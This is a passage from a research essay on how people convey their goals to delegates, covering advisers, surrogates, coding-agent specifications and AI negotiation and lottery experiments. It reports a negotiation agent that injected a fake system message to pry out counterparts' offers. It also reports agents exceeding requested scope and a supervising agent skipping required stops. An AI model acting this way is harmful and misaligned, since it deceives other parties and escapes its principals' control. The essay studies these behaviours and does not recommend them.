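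Clients may have benefited from some of this influence. The working paper estimates that having an adviser raised the risky share by 30 percentage points among households whose use of an adviser depended on a change in regulation. With stocks returning 6 percentage points more than safe assets, that increase is worth about 1.8% a year. But clients paid about 1.7% a year more than a life cycle fund would have cost, and such a fund adjusts risk by age without a risk questionnaire.

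It is harder to say how well the answers predict what clients would do by themselves, because an adviser who sees "high risk tolerance" on a form may buy more stocks for that reason. That would link answers to holdings even if the client would panic in a crash. A better test would compare what clients said they would do in a market fall with what they did in the next one, then ask the same questions again to see whether their answers had changed.

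The data suggest that clients differ in lasting ways that their recorded characteristics miss. Among clients in the working paper who switched advisers, persistent differences between individuals explained 30% of the variation in risk-taking, and adding the advisers' identity raised that to 45%. In the full sample, recorded characteristics explained 13%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but a better questionnaire might capture some of what the recorded characteristics miss.

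Clients can also ignore good advice. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2011) report that unbiased financial advice did not help retail customers who did not follow it. A robo-adviser with permission to trade avoids that problem, but its clients lose a chance to notice that the form misrepresented what they want.

### What carries over to an AI delegate

Some problems with surrogates arise because they are human and have preferences of their own. *Research Advance Directives* cites a study by Marks and Arkes in which 62.5% of surrogates made judgments that reflected their own wishes for the patient rather than the patient's preferences. In a nationally representative survey experiment, Nicholas, Langa, Halpern and colleagues (2024) asked people to make decisions for imagined patients. When a patient's wishes were unclear, respondents tended to choose what they would want for themselves.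 They were also more likely to ignore a clear request for life-extending treatment if the patient had dementia.

Surrogates may also not see following the patient's preferences as their main job. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being. Sudore and Fried point out that most patients want their relatives to have some leeway. A surrogate who departs from the directive may therefore be doing what the patient would have wanted, even though a match rate counts the departure as an error.

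The Canadian advisers are probably a closer parallel to an AI agent than the spouses are, because the agent has to fill gaps in its instructions but won't have to nurse the patient at home or grieve afterward. If a model has a default for what counts as a sensible portfolio or a comfortable flight, everyone who leaves that field blank will get much the same one. The agent's maker could measure this as Foerster and colleagues did, by checking how much the agent's choices vary with what users say about themselves.

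The null result for directives may not carry over so well to AI agents. Most of Ditto's surrogates were married to the patient, so the form could help only by adding to what they had learned over years together. An agent with no prior information about its principal could learn far more from a form, though one with access to years of the principal's emails and purchases would be closer to the spouse's position.

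Instructions to an AI agent have almost the same wording problems as medical directives. "Book it if the price is reasonable" leaves the agent to decide whether the price is reasonable, just as "if my condition is irreversible" leaves a medical delegate to decide whether the illness is irreversible. A precise rule can fail too, as the refusal of a ventilator does in the heart failure case. A "why does this matter?" field would help here as well. If the traveler writes "no overnight layovers, because I need to sleep before the meeting," the agent can see that the rule matters less on the way home. In another field, the traveler could say whether the agent may depart from the rule, must never do so, or should check first.

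A surrogate can rarely check with the patient before deciding, because a medical directive takes effect when the patient can no longer answer. The patient therefore has to anticipate illnesses that may be years away. A traveler using an AI agent can usually answer a message, so they need to settle in advance only what the agent might have to decide before they reply.

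## Specification documents in software, for people and for coding agents

Like a medical directive, a software specification gives instructions to someone who will act on them later, but it is usually much longer, and its writers can test the product against it. Before work begins, it sets out the requirements, which are statements of what the product must do or contain. Developers have written specifications for human programmers for decades, and many now write them for AI agents that produce the code. Writing one seems to help people work out what they want, but there is little evidence that a longer or more formal document leads to better software.

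### What requirements engineering does

Requirements engineers find out what a system should do. They interview the people who will use it or pay for it, settle disagreements, write down the requirements, and track changes while programmers build the system.

Suppose an airline wants a new booking website. A requirement can be missing because nobody consulted the staff who arrange wheelchairs. It can be wrong because a manager guessed that customers want to see the cheapest flight first. Requirements can conflict, as when the sales team wants to let people book without an account and the fraud team wants every buyer to have one. And a correct requirement about baggage fees can go out of date if the law changes during the project.

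Under the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, each requirement should have a single clear meaning, cover one thing, and be possible to check, and the whole set should be complete and consistent. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network tool that must return results within 5 seconds on networks of up to 500 devices. If the requirement were only that the tool be "fast," a colleague would probably ask how fast, but an AI agent may just pick a number. One developer's team writes "must" and never "should," because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

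A carefully worded requirement can still be wrong. The five-second limit would be just as clear if users needed an answer in one second. Someone who checks only the document also can't tell that the wheelchair staff took no part in the discussions.

The usual argument for spending time on requirements is that mistakes cost more to fix later. Berry's *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming* collects several estimates, including one from 1981 that correcting a requirements error costs 5 times as much during design as at the start, 10 times as much during coding, and 50 times as much during testing. These ratios date from when people wrote all code by hand. AI agents have made rewriting code much cheaper, but someone still has to notice when it does the wrong thing.

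### The FBI's Virtual Case File

In 2001, the FBI began a modernization project called Trilogy. Part of it was to improve five old investigative applications, including the main case system, and the contractor SAIC won that work. The project's failure is documented chiefly in *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), an audit by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. One project manager told the auditors that IT managers had chosen the five applications by assuming what would help agents and analysts most, without evaluating what they needed.

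The attacks of September 11 exposed how badly the FBI shared information. That December, the bureau told SAIC to stop building a web interface for the old programs and to design a complete replacement, the Virtual Case File. In the first half of 2002, FBI staff and the contractors' engineers met to plan what the new system should do. Agents would enter case information in standard electronic fields instead of on paper, attach photographs and scanned evidence, request money for a case, follow it from one field office to another, and find everything about it in one search. The two sides agreed on an 800-page set of requirements that November, according to Goldstein's (2005) account of the project in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

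The requirements kept changing. One manager estimated that Trilogy's scope grew by about 80%, partly because the FBI needed tighter security after discovering that one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy. SAIC delivered a first version in December 2003, and the FBI rejected it because it was not a working system and did not meet the requirements. Engineers the FBI brought in the next month found 37 basic design flaws. For example, one server's backup sat directly below it, so a spilled can of soda could destroy both. The FBI abandoned the system in March 2005, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Pre-Acquisition Planning for and Controls over the Sentinel Case Management System* (2006). By then, the cost of this part of Trilogy had reached $170 million, up from an original budget of $119 million.

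The DOJ Office of the Inspector General gave eight causes for Trilogy's troubles, starting with "poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements." The others were:

- weak contracts
- poor management of IT investments
- no overall plan of the FBI's systems
- constant turnover, with 15 key IT managers since November 2001
- unrealistic schedules
- poor coordination between the two contractors
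- a failure to act on earlier warnings

The FBI was in a hurry and did not yet know what it wanted, so it signed contracts that covered the contractors' costs without setting firm milestones or penalties. Congressional investigators from the Surveys and Investigations Staff emphasized management more, citing a lack of program management expertise and disciplined engineering.

More documentation would probably have helped at the start, because within months the FBI's reviewers were warning that nobody had written the requirements down. But by the end of 2002, SAIC had 800 pages of requirements. An arbitrator later examined 59 problems with the delivered software and attributed 19 to the FBI's changes to its requirements and 40 to SAIC's errors. So even a document that prevented all the FBI's changes would have left about two-thirds of the problems.

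The outside engineers said the FBI had relied too heavily on describing what the system should achieve for its users, and that it also needed enough engineering knowledge to direct the contractor's technical work and recognize a bad design. This suggests that clear objectives are not enough, because a good specification gives less protection to a principal who cannot judge the delegate's work.

The auditors advised the FBI to freeze its critical requirements before signing another contract. This would have prevented some of the changes, but freezing them in the summer of 2001 would have left the FBI with a web interface for a system it no longer considered adequate. Their advice to set milestones seems more useful, because a principal who checks a small finished part can correct both the work and the requirements before paying for the rest.

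### Whether better requirements lead to better software

People who argue for better requirements often cite the Standish Group, a consulting firm. It reported in 1994 that only 16% of software projects finished on time and on budget with all their planned features, and that 31% were canceled. Managers named incomplete requirements and a lack of user input among the main causes. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) objected that Standish's average cost overrun of 189% was far above those in other surveys from the period, and that the firm may have collected mostly failed projects. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) pointed out that Standish's definition of success measures how well a team forecasts, so a team can count as successful by padding its budget. Managers' opinions about why a project failed also can't show that better requirements would have saved it.

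Research on how to gather requirements is more careful, but it mostly doesn't examine the finished software. In a review of experiments, Davis and colleagues (2006) concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective methods, while card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. A structured interview resembles a form with someone present to ask follow-up questions, so this finding mildly supports using set questions. But the studies in that review, and the 30 that Dieste and Juristo (2011) later combined, mainly measured how much information each method produced or how long it took.

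Frattini and colleagues tested how flawed requirements affect the next step of the work. They gave 25 people four requirements, some of them flawed, and asked them to diagram the things each one described and the links between them. Quality reviews count both passive voice and ambiguous pronouns as defects. In the study, passive voice did little harm, but ambiguous pronouns often led people to draw the wrong links. Claudino and colleagues note that little evidence connects the quality of requirements to how projects turn out.

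### What a coding agent's template asks for

In spec-driven development, a person and an AI agent write a specification, and a coding agent then builds software from it. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) distinguishes three levels. In "spec-first" work, the specification guides the first version of the code. In "spec-anchored" work, developers update the specification along with the code. In "spec-as-source" work, they edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

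Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, nearly all added since the start of 2025. Amazon's Kiro splits the work into separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit similarly turns requirements into plans, tasks and validation steps, according to GitHub's owner, Microsoft (2026).

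Spec Kit's specification template has eight main parts. The table applies them to an imaginary travel website feature that warns about overnight layovers.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Name, date and status | "Overnight layover warning," draft |
| User story | Who wants the feature and why, its priority, and how to test it | "As a traveler, I need to see overnight layovers before I pay, so that I don't book one by accident" |
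| Acceptance scenarios | Concrete cases in a Given/When/Then format | "Given a wait from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., when the traveler selects the flight, then a warning appears" |
| Edge cases | Unusual situations | The traveler changes airports during the layover |
| Functional requirements | What the software must or must not do | "The site MUST show the warning before payment" |
| Key entities | The things the software keeps data about | Flights, layovers, airports |
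| Success criteria | How to tell that the feature works | Every flight with an overnight layover has a warning |
| Assumptions | What the authors take for granted | The airlines' timetables are correct |

This template captures much more than the payment mandates and pop-up forms that other AI agents use. The user story includes a reason, and listing edge cases helps identify some of the problems a pre-mortem would. The template has a priority for deciding which story to build first, but it has no field for a tradeoff, such as how much slower the page may become in order to show a more accurate warning.

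*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) tested which parts of the instructions matter. The model Kimi K3 worked on five bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. Smékal wrote twelve versions of the instructions for each task and ran each version 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, 2,700 runs in total.

Removing the edge cases, functional requirements, key entities, success criteria and assumptions one at a time made the runs about 2% to 5% cheaper. Without the acceptance scenarios, the agent took 7% more steps. Cutting the document down to the header and user story raised the cost by 29.7%. But at the lowest effort, a pasted error log was the cheapest of the realistic versions on four of the five tasks. The agent seems to have benefited most from seeing exactly which cases had to work.

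None of these cuts measurably changed how often the agent fixed the bug. But the agent fixed at least 98% of the bugs in four of the five tasks, which left almost no room for improvement. The cost figures cover only the agent's runs, not the work of writing the specification. Because existing tests defined a correct fix, the experiment could not show whether the template helps people discover what they want.

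### How people use the templates

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools. They also analyzed 99 Reddit posts and comments and examined specifications from 266 active, popular projects.

Usually the agent writes the first draft and the person corrects it. This makes the task easier, because people can recognize more objectives than they can recall. Some participants said reading the draft showed them what they had not yet decided. One reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?" Another said writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself."

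Reviewing a draft specification only helps if the person reads it, but most interviewees who used the tools but hadn't built one read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. In the 266 projects, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines. Some of the review may have happened elsewhere. Still, if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three, and the tests won't catch it.

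Users also depart from the tools' instructions. Under the instructions for Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another popular tool, specifications should leave out implementation details, but 77.6% of the specifications include them. People add these details when they expect the agent to struggle or when it lacks information, such as how the company's internal systems work. About 82% of the specifications describe new features, and many practitioners skip specifications for small tasks and bugs. Smékal therefore tested the template on the kind of work people often do without it.

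Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this from the effect of better models. One participant gave the models most of the credit. One team reported on Reddit that spec-driven development typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The Reddit post is weak evidence, but so are the favorable interviews, because the participants had volunteered and many had their own tools to promote.

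Individual developers disagree too. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer rebuilt part of a hobby app with Spec Kit and complained of "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits for the agent. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Spec Kit* (2026) describes two camps, one that trusts increasingly capable agents to work with minimal structure and another that prefers defined workflows and detailed specifications.

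### Specification quality and code quality

Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 projects on ten qualities, mostly taken from the international standard. They scored each quality from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 30. They then compared the scores with measures of the projects' code and activity. The table gives the median for projects with low, medium and high scores.

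| Measure | 18 or below | 19 to 22 | 23 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Bugs per 1,000 lines of code | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

Team size may explain why the projects with the best specifications look healthier. As the last row shows, they had about four times as many contributors as the projects with the worst ones. A larger team may have more experienced programmers and more people to review code, and it has more reason to write things down. Claudino and colleagues did not adjust for team size, programming language or project type, and they call the results exploratory. The specifications could also be better because the projects were already well run, which may make documents easier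 to keep in order.

The relationships are also weak. The strongest rank correlation with any of these measures is 0.21, so the scores account for only about 4% of the variation in projects' rankings. Vulnerabilities were most common in the middle group, so they do not fall steadily as specifications improve. The share of bug fixes is based on labels such as "fix:" at the start of developers' descriptions of their changes, so it partly reflects how a team labels its work.

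Hill's 2026 study is much larger, with 88,052 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 119 projects, and it directly examines whether spec-driven development reduces defects. But it identifies spec-driven development by signs such as a linked issue or a reference to a design document. Developers used both long before coding agents existed, and Agarwal and colleagues do not consider the study's results directly comparable to their own.

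### Comparisons with direct prompting

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes several small experiments by one researcher. In one, two strong models wrote ten kinds of short programs. They succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote the code straight away, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases first without writing a specification. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from thinking before coding, whether or not the model writes a formal document.

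The researcher also had models build a banking service that had to obey 20 rules, such as never creating or destroying money. A weak model scored 23.8% when it wrote only the code, and the same when it wrote a specification and the code in one response. It scored 45% when it wrote the specification first and built the service in a separate step. The improvement could be due to chance, since there were only four runs of each kind, or to the model getting a second pass at the problem. A strong model gained only about 2 points from working with a specification, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

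*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) found similarly modest effects from a fixed workflow. It tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 80 tasks, with or without instructions to research, plan, implement and verify.

| Thinking effort | Solved without the workflow | Solved with it | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 35 | +56% |
| Medium | 36 | 40 | +6% |
| High | 40 | 43 | −7% |

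The gains of three and four tasks could easily be chance.

In all of these tests, the model planned or wrote its specification from the task it already had, so the extra text added nothing about what a person wanted. The tests can show whether a model works better when it organizes its thoughts, but not whether it works better when the person delegating the task tells it more.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the main benefit of a specification goes to developers, who have to work out their goals before delegating. They propose giving people the same tasks under three conditions: writing a specification that the agent receives, writing one that the agent never sees, and writing none. If the specification helps even when the agent never sees it, the benefit comes from writing it. Any practice that makes people think first, such as the planning modes built into coding agents, might then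 work as well.

The evidence is better for one kind of field, a statement of what the agent may and may not do. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without a block stating what was authorized and what was out of scope, and in none of the runs where the prompt ended with one. The agent used an older model, GLM-4.6, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the two prompts differed only in that block.

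A specification may also help people check the finished work. In the InfoQ study, five experienced reviewers looked for places where AI-written banking code departed from the agreed design. Each reviewed one service with the full specification and another with only a list of the functions the code offered.

| | With the specification | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
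| Share of findings tied to a specific requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The zero was inevitable because those reviewers had no requirements to cite. Being able to cite one is still useful when a client and a contractor disagree about who is at fault, as the FBI and SAIC did. More worryingly, the reviewers tended to be more confident with the specification, although they found no more of the errors. With only five people, the difference in confidence may not be real, but a reviewer who feels surer after missing half the errors may approve code that still needs fixing.

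### Specifications that go out of date

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways that code can stop matching its specification. Suppose the specification says that a website should log people out after 30 minutes. If the agent builds it with a 60-minute limit, it has departed from the specification. If the team later decides that 60 minutes is better and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. An automatic check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but someone who knows what the team wants has to say which number is right.

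Some practitioners update one specification as the software changes, some write a new one for each change and keep the old ones, and a few throw specifications away once the code exists. Of the files in the 266 projects, 81.5% have only one recorded version. Fewer than that are neglected, because the count misses edits made before someone moved a file, and many of the files record completed changes and don't need updating. Implementation details probably become outdated first. Three-quarters of the specifications that include them name particular functions, files, data structures or software versions, which can change while the software's purpose stays the same.

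A stale document is more dangerous when its reader follows it literally. A programmer who finds instructions that contradict the code may ask a colleague. Abdo and Brom cite 320 runs with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, in which an instruction file no longer matched the code. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices unless a further instruction corrected them.

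Rules for keeping documents and work consistent can fail in the same way if an agent applies them. Abdo and Brom studied their own workflow, in which a supervising agent had to stop work whenever it found a change that no task had declared. The agent recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work only four times. Continuing was often reasonable, because many of the changes came from requests the two researchers had made along the way, but the agent was deciding for itself when the rule applied.

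The risk depends on how long the instructions stay in force. The specification for a single flight purchase is no longer needed once the agent buys the ticket. A standing instruction to book the cheapest flight for every work trip can outlast the budget cut that prompted it, so it should include a date for the principal to review it.

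## What AI agents decide when users write the instructions

Economists and psychologists have varied what people tell an AI agent about their wishes and then examined its decisions, which most of the coding experiments did not do. Their experiments involve gambles, a used car and dice, which are very different from booking a flight, but the researchers often know what each person would have chosen or what their goal was.

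### Choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran the most direct comparison. They tested people on lotteries, where preferences are easier to measure. Between February and April 2026, American adults went online and chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. For example, one lottery might pay a moderate sum for certain, and the other a larger sum with some risk of paying nothing. Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their 13 choices, but saw no sample prompts.

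Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each person, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One agent received the person's 13 choices and the other received the person's prompt. Both agents and the person then chose from 13 new, similar pairs. The person did not know that the researchers would grade the agents against these answers. People had a reason to write a useful prompt, because a random draw decided whether their bonus depended on their own picks or on an agent's. The researchers dropped six people whose prompts were useless (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267 people.

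| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and prompts is statistically significant but small, at less than half a decision per person over 13 lotteries. It looks larger when compared with the gains over the agent's baseline. The agent got 65% of decisions right by guessing what people in general would want, and the prompt added six points to that while the choices added nine. The highest achievable accuracy is unknown, but it must be below 100%, because people do not always make the same choice when they face the same gamble twice.

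Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices. It values a payment of x dollars as:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

γ measures how strongly the person dislikes risk, as it does in the formula for dividing a portfolio between stocks and safe assets. The model multiplies the value of each possible payment by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the lottery with the higher total, allowing for some random error. It matched 75% of the new choices, indistinguishable from the agent's 74%. So the agent was making good use of the choices, and a single number, γ, captures most of what anyone could predict about a person from them.

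That may explain why the agent needed so few examples. Two choices matched the prompt if they came from hard pairs, where the lotteries were close in value, or from pairs designed to expose a common inconsistency. Two choices from easy pairs were not enough, because nearly everyone picks the same lottery in those pairs. Such a choice reveals little about the person, like a "yes" to pain relief on a medical directive.

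If anything, the conditions of the comparison favored the prompts, because people wrote them right after making 13 practice decisions and could look back at those decisions. A traveler typing a request into an app usually hasn't had such practice.

### Why the prompts conveyed less

To test whether the problem was written prompts in general, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 choices and the instructions people had received, and asked it to write the prompt. A new agent using Claude's prompts scored 73%, significantly better than one using the prompts people wrote and about as well as one using the choices themselves. A written prompt can therefore convey nearly all the information in the choices that is useful for prediction, but the prompts people wrote did not. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Words such as "highest" and "chance" were about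 five times as frequent in people's prompts as in Claude's, while "expected" and "value" were about seven times as frequent in Claude's.

Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to articulate their preferences, but their results fit more than one kind of struggle. Someone who writes "always take the highest chance of winning" may have a more complicated rule in mind but lack the words for it. Another person may write the same instruction because they believe it is their rule, even though they abandon it whenever the safe prize is small. A longer text box might help the first person, but the second needs to see their own choices, or some consequences of the rule, to notice the mistake.

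The researchers' other evidence on this point is weak. People whose prompts more closely resembled Claude's had smaller gaps between their two agents, but the resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in those gaps.

The result suggests that an agent could fill in a form by asking the user to make a few difficult choices, drafting a description of their preferences, and letting them correct it. But the quality of the draft depends on the model that writes it. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote scored 71%, no better than the human-written ones. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it worked from Claude's prompts, so the weakness was in the prompts it wrote. Nobody has tested whether people's corrections would improve such a draft or make it worse.

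Models also differ in what they do when a person's words and choices conflict. Claude's two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the lottery pairs. When given both the prompt and the choices for those pairs, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time; the corresponding figure for GPT-5.4 was 49%. Adding a form to an agent that already has the user's purchase history could therefore override that history in one product but not in another.

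### Who gained from showing choices

The agent that had people's choices did better for 46% of them, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this spread is luck, since a single decision changes a person's match rate by almost eight points.

One group did gain reliably. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk, the person should still choose the $30, because dividing both expected utilities by four doesn't change which is larger. Many people switch to the $40 anyway. These reversals are named after the economist Maurice Allais, who wrote about them in 1953.

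Six of the 13 pairs tested for such reversals, and each person could show up to four. The two agents did about equally well for the quarter of people who showed none. With each additional reversal, the match rate fell by 4.1 points for the agent given the prompt and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. For people who showed all four, the match rate was about seven points higher for the agent given the choices.

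Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. A person who follows expected utility theory only has to convey how much they value each amount of money. Someone who treats certainty as special has to convey that too, and may not know they do it, even though their choices automatically reflect it. Travelers who answer "it depends" could be in the same position, such as one who accepts delays on holiday but not before a meeting. The gap was also smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI tools, possibly because they wrote better prompts.

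People were poor judges of which method suited them. Before the second set of lotteries, each person chose whether to give another agent their choices or their prompt. Excluding ties, 56% picked the method that worked better for them, which is not significantly more than half.

This is weaker evidence of misjudgment than it seems. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 pairs for a typical person, so the "better" agent often won by a single decision, and even someone with perfect insight could not have predicted which agent would win. People's beliefs are stronger evidence. Most (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference. Those who picked the prompt thought on average that it did better, but it did worse.

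Asking users which interface they like is therefore a bad way to choose one. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found a similar mismatch when 243 people played a three-player bargaining game with AI help. They preferred an AI that only advised them, but groups earned the most when players could delegate their moves to an AI.

It is uncertain how far the lottery results apply to other decisions. Lotteries show every payment and probability on the screen, and people differ mainly in their attitude to risk. Flights differ in many more ways, and an agent might need dozens of choices to learn about all of them. Choices are also a poor way to convey facts. Past bookings would not reveal that a traveler has to be in Denver by noon on Thursday, but the traveler could enter that in a text box or date field in seconds. The study's result is best read as a point about tradeoffs, and it agrees with the evidence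 that weights inferred from choices are somewhat less biased than stated ones. Ellis and Huang add that choices can mislead when people act against their own long-term interests.

### When everyone has the same goal

A person can also know exactly what they want and still instruct an agent badly. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra isolated this problem by giving everyone the same goal. Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks" for AI agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. If the agents failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Participants earned a bonus proportional to the money their agents captured. They saw examples of good and bad playbooks and could run as many practice negotiations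 as they liked. A separate group haggled over the same car themselves.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results were, if anything, more spread out when agents negotiated than when people negotiated in person. They should have been fairly uniform if the agents had simply pursued the goal they had. eLLMo, a company that sells AI-simulated shoppers, cites the study in support of its product. Its summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents and that about 35% of the deals between people split the money evenly, compared with about 14% of the deals between agents.

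Much of the variation in outcomes came from the playbooks. In the study by Imas and colleagues, differences in the playbooks' text, measured with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text means), explained 63% of the variation. The writers' demographics, personality and similar traits explained about 17%. eLLMo reports that about 73% of the variation depended on which individuals had written the two playbooks. The 63% and 73% figures can both be right because knowing who wrote a playbook accounts for everything in it, while an embedding captures only part of it. Switching to better models made little difference.

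The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency." It seems to differ from skill at haggling. In eLLMo's account, women did worse than men as sellers when they negotiated in person, but their agents did better than the men's. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions.

The playbooks in the experiment differed in tactics, not goals, and a form that only collects objectives has no field for tactics. Everyone would have filled in the usual fields identically, with "get the best price" as the objective and $18,000 or $22,000 as the limit. If the agents had worked only from those answers, nearly all the variation due to the author would have disappeared. That would probably have helped people who wrote weak playbooks and hurt those whose playbooks beat the model's default strategy.

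A better decision is also harder to define when two sides bargain over a fixed sum, because a form that helps one side negotiate may do so entirely at the other's expense. If every buyer and seller became equally fluent, the average share would stay at $2,000 a side, apart from any deals that would otherwise have fallen through.

### What good negotiating instructions contained

A competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives some idea of which negotiating tactics work. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other 180,098 times. The final round covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. A model scored every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, which includes friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, which includes firmness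 and pressing one's own interests.

Agents with warmer prompts did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals, though they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got more from each deal but closed fewer. One agent told to use "ruthless tactics" often failed because its counterparts walked away. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, warns that warmth may matter less when the other side has no good alternative. The researchers did not assign the prompts at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects.

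The overall winner's prompt was much like an elicitation form. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the agent, NegoMate, had to analyze its role and objectives, work out how much each issue mattered, and set a walk-away point before every negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe in more detail what is evidently the same prompt, which had the agent rank primary and secondary objectives, set an acceptable price range, estimate the other side's priorities, and compare several strategies. NegoMate earned the most points of any agent in negotiations over several issues and left the second-best impression on its counterparts.

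But the agent filled in the answers itself, using goals the scenario had already given it, so the result has the same limit as the tests in which models wrote their own specifications. NegoMate was also just one of 451 agents, and nobody ran its prompt without the list of preparations to see how much they contributed.

Another successful entry shows a risk in telling an agent too much. Inject+Voss sent its counterparts a fake system message that asked them to list three offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many counterparts revealed their positions. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings of the experience placed it in the bottom 12%.

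A maximum price is one of the most useful things a principal can put on a form, but also one of the most damaging to reveal. Keeping it out of the purchase mandate guards against one leak, but an agent that knows the limit can still reveal it in conversation. It would be safer to withhold the limit from the agent and have separate software check each payment against it, though the agent may then waste time on deals it cannot make.

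Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested instructions in trades of people's own belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. The agents then traded in an office marketplace without checking back with them and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on whether their items sold or on how much they paid as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews, by about $26 on average. These findings seem to conflict with the MIT results, but the prompts in the MIT competition were full strategies written by people trying to win, whereas the interviews produced brief requests about tone.

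The choice of model mattered more than the bargaining style. When Anthropic assigned models at random, agents running Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more than agents running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees barely noticed the difference, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one round and Haiku in a comparable round ranked the Haiku results higher.

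One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interview had captured his taste but not the fact that he already owned the board. A shopping form with the question "Do you already own one?" would have revealed this. The project did not compare the interview with any other way of collecting instructions, and its participants were volunteers at the company that makes the model.

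### How the format changes what people ask for

In these experiments, a better format more accurately conveys what the principal wants. Experiments on dishonesty suggest that the format can also change what the principal asks for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used a game in which people roll a die in private, report the result, and earn that number of cents. Nobody can check the roll, so people can earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report ten rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways.

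| How people gave their instructions | What they filled in | Share who chose honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Their own ten reports | 95% |
| Rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | One of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Goal | A dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

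A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all, produced almost the same percentages among those who did.

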